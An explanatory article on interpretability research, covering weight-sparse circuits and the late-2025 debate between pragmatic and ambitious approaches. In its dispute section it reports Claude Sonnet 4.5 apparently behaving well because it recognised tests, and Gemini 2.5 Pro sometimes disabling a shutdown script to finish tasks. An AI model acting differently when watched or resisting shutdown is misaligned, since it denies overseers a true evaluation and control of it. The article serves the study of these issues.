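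The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began, then copies the type of mark to the place where the quotation has to end.

Another task is to close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as text without open brackets is added, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

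That is good evidence of understanding in the ordinary sense. The researchers predicted a failure from a short description of the mechanism, without searching for it, and the prediction also held for models they had not analyzed.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. This is far more than the doubling that ARC had in mind, and nobody knows whether the multiple would stay fixed as the models grow. Each circuit also took a researcher about a day to interpret. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. They think it infeasible to interpret the most advanced models fully in this way, or to train readable models that match them.

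The researchers have two ideas for making the method useful anyway. They could train readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger networks contain the same patterns. They could also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed a sparse model's neuron for the type of quotation mark, translated the change to a dense model, and made that model much more likely to choose the other mark.

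Sparse networks may also suit automation better. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of simple parts to describe is holding automated interpretability back, and sparse circuits would supply them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, report that even single weights in these networks appear interpretable.

### The dispute of late 2025

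By the time the sparse circuits appeared, some of the field's best-known researchers, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team explained that it had moved to problems where partial knowledge of a model might make advanced AI safer, and it urged others to do the same.

Its main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model was behaving well because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern of activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple technique had worked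 better than more complex ones.

The DeepMind team drew a similar lesson from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced a model's activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough. The team learned more from proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for a distant goal. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

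The team also recommends trying the easiest method first. Its researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to study its internals.

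Pragmatic work of this kind can be checked by whether a method improves the result of a task, and it often requires few resources. But it isn't meant to be general. Subtracting one pattern from one model answered a single question, which a person had to think of first.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse circuits, defended the older goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares understanding a mechanism to inspecting a program with a debugger as it runs, rather than guessing at the fault from printed messages. Understanding the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, especially on future systems unlike today's.

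Gao thinks his side can measure its progress too. One test replaces a model's real activations with those predicted from written descriptions, then checks whether the model still works. On the strictest such tests researchers can devise, he says, every existing technique scores "precisely zero". He regards this as room for improvement and points to the progress since 2022, when a well-known circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen whole attention heads. The sparse circuits for tasks of similar difficulty need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is a small part of a head). The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because his team trained its models to be readable.

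A score of zero could equally mean that the goal is out of reach. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that a person can't hold all the detail a large model has absorbed from the world. Looking up only the relevant detail for each question doesn't solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter had once hoped that heuristic arguments could show this, but had become less optimistic because of behaviour such as self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one part.

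The pragmatic approach also has critics. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the approach makes interpretability compete with methods that avoid the work of looking inside a model. Research then survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. Pando illustrates the danger, since its scoring would favour a good guesser over someone who understood half of the mechanism. Another critic doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants some of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

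The two camps disagree more about how to spend the next few years than about the facts. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, and the DeepMind team says it cannot rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time. The *Pando* results support the team's insistence on testing tools against simple alternatives. They give less support to its hope that such tests will soon lead to better tools, since 78 attempts to improve the score raised it by only a point or two.
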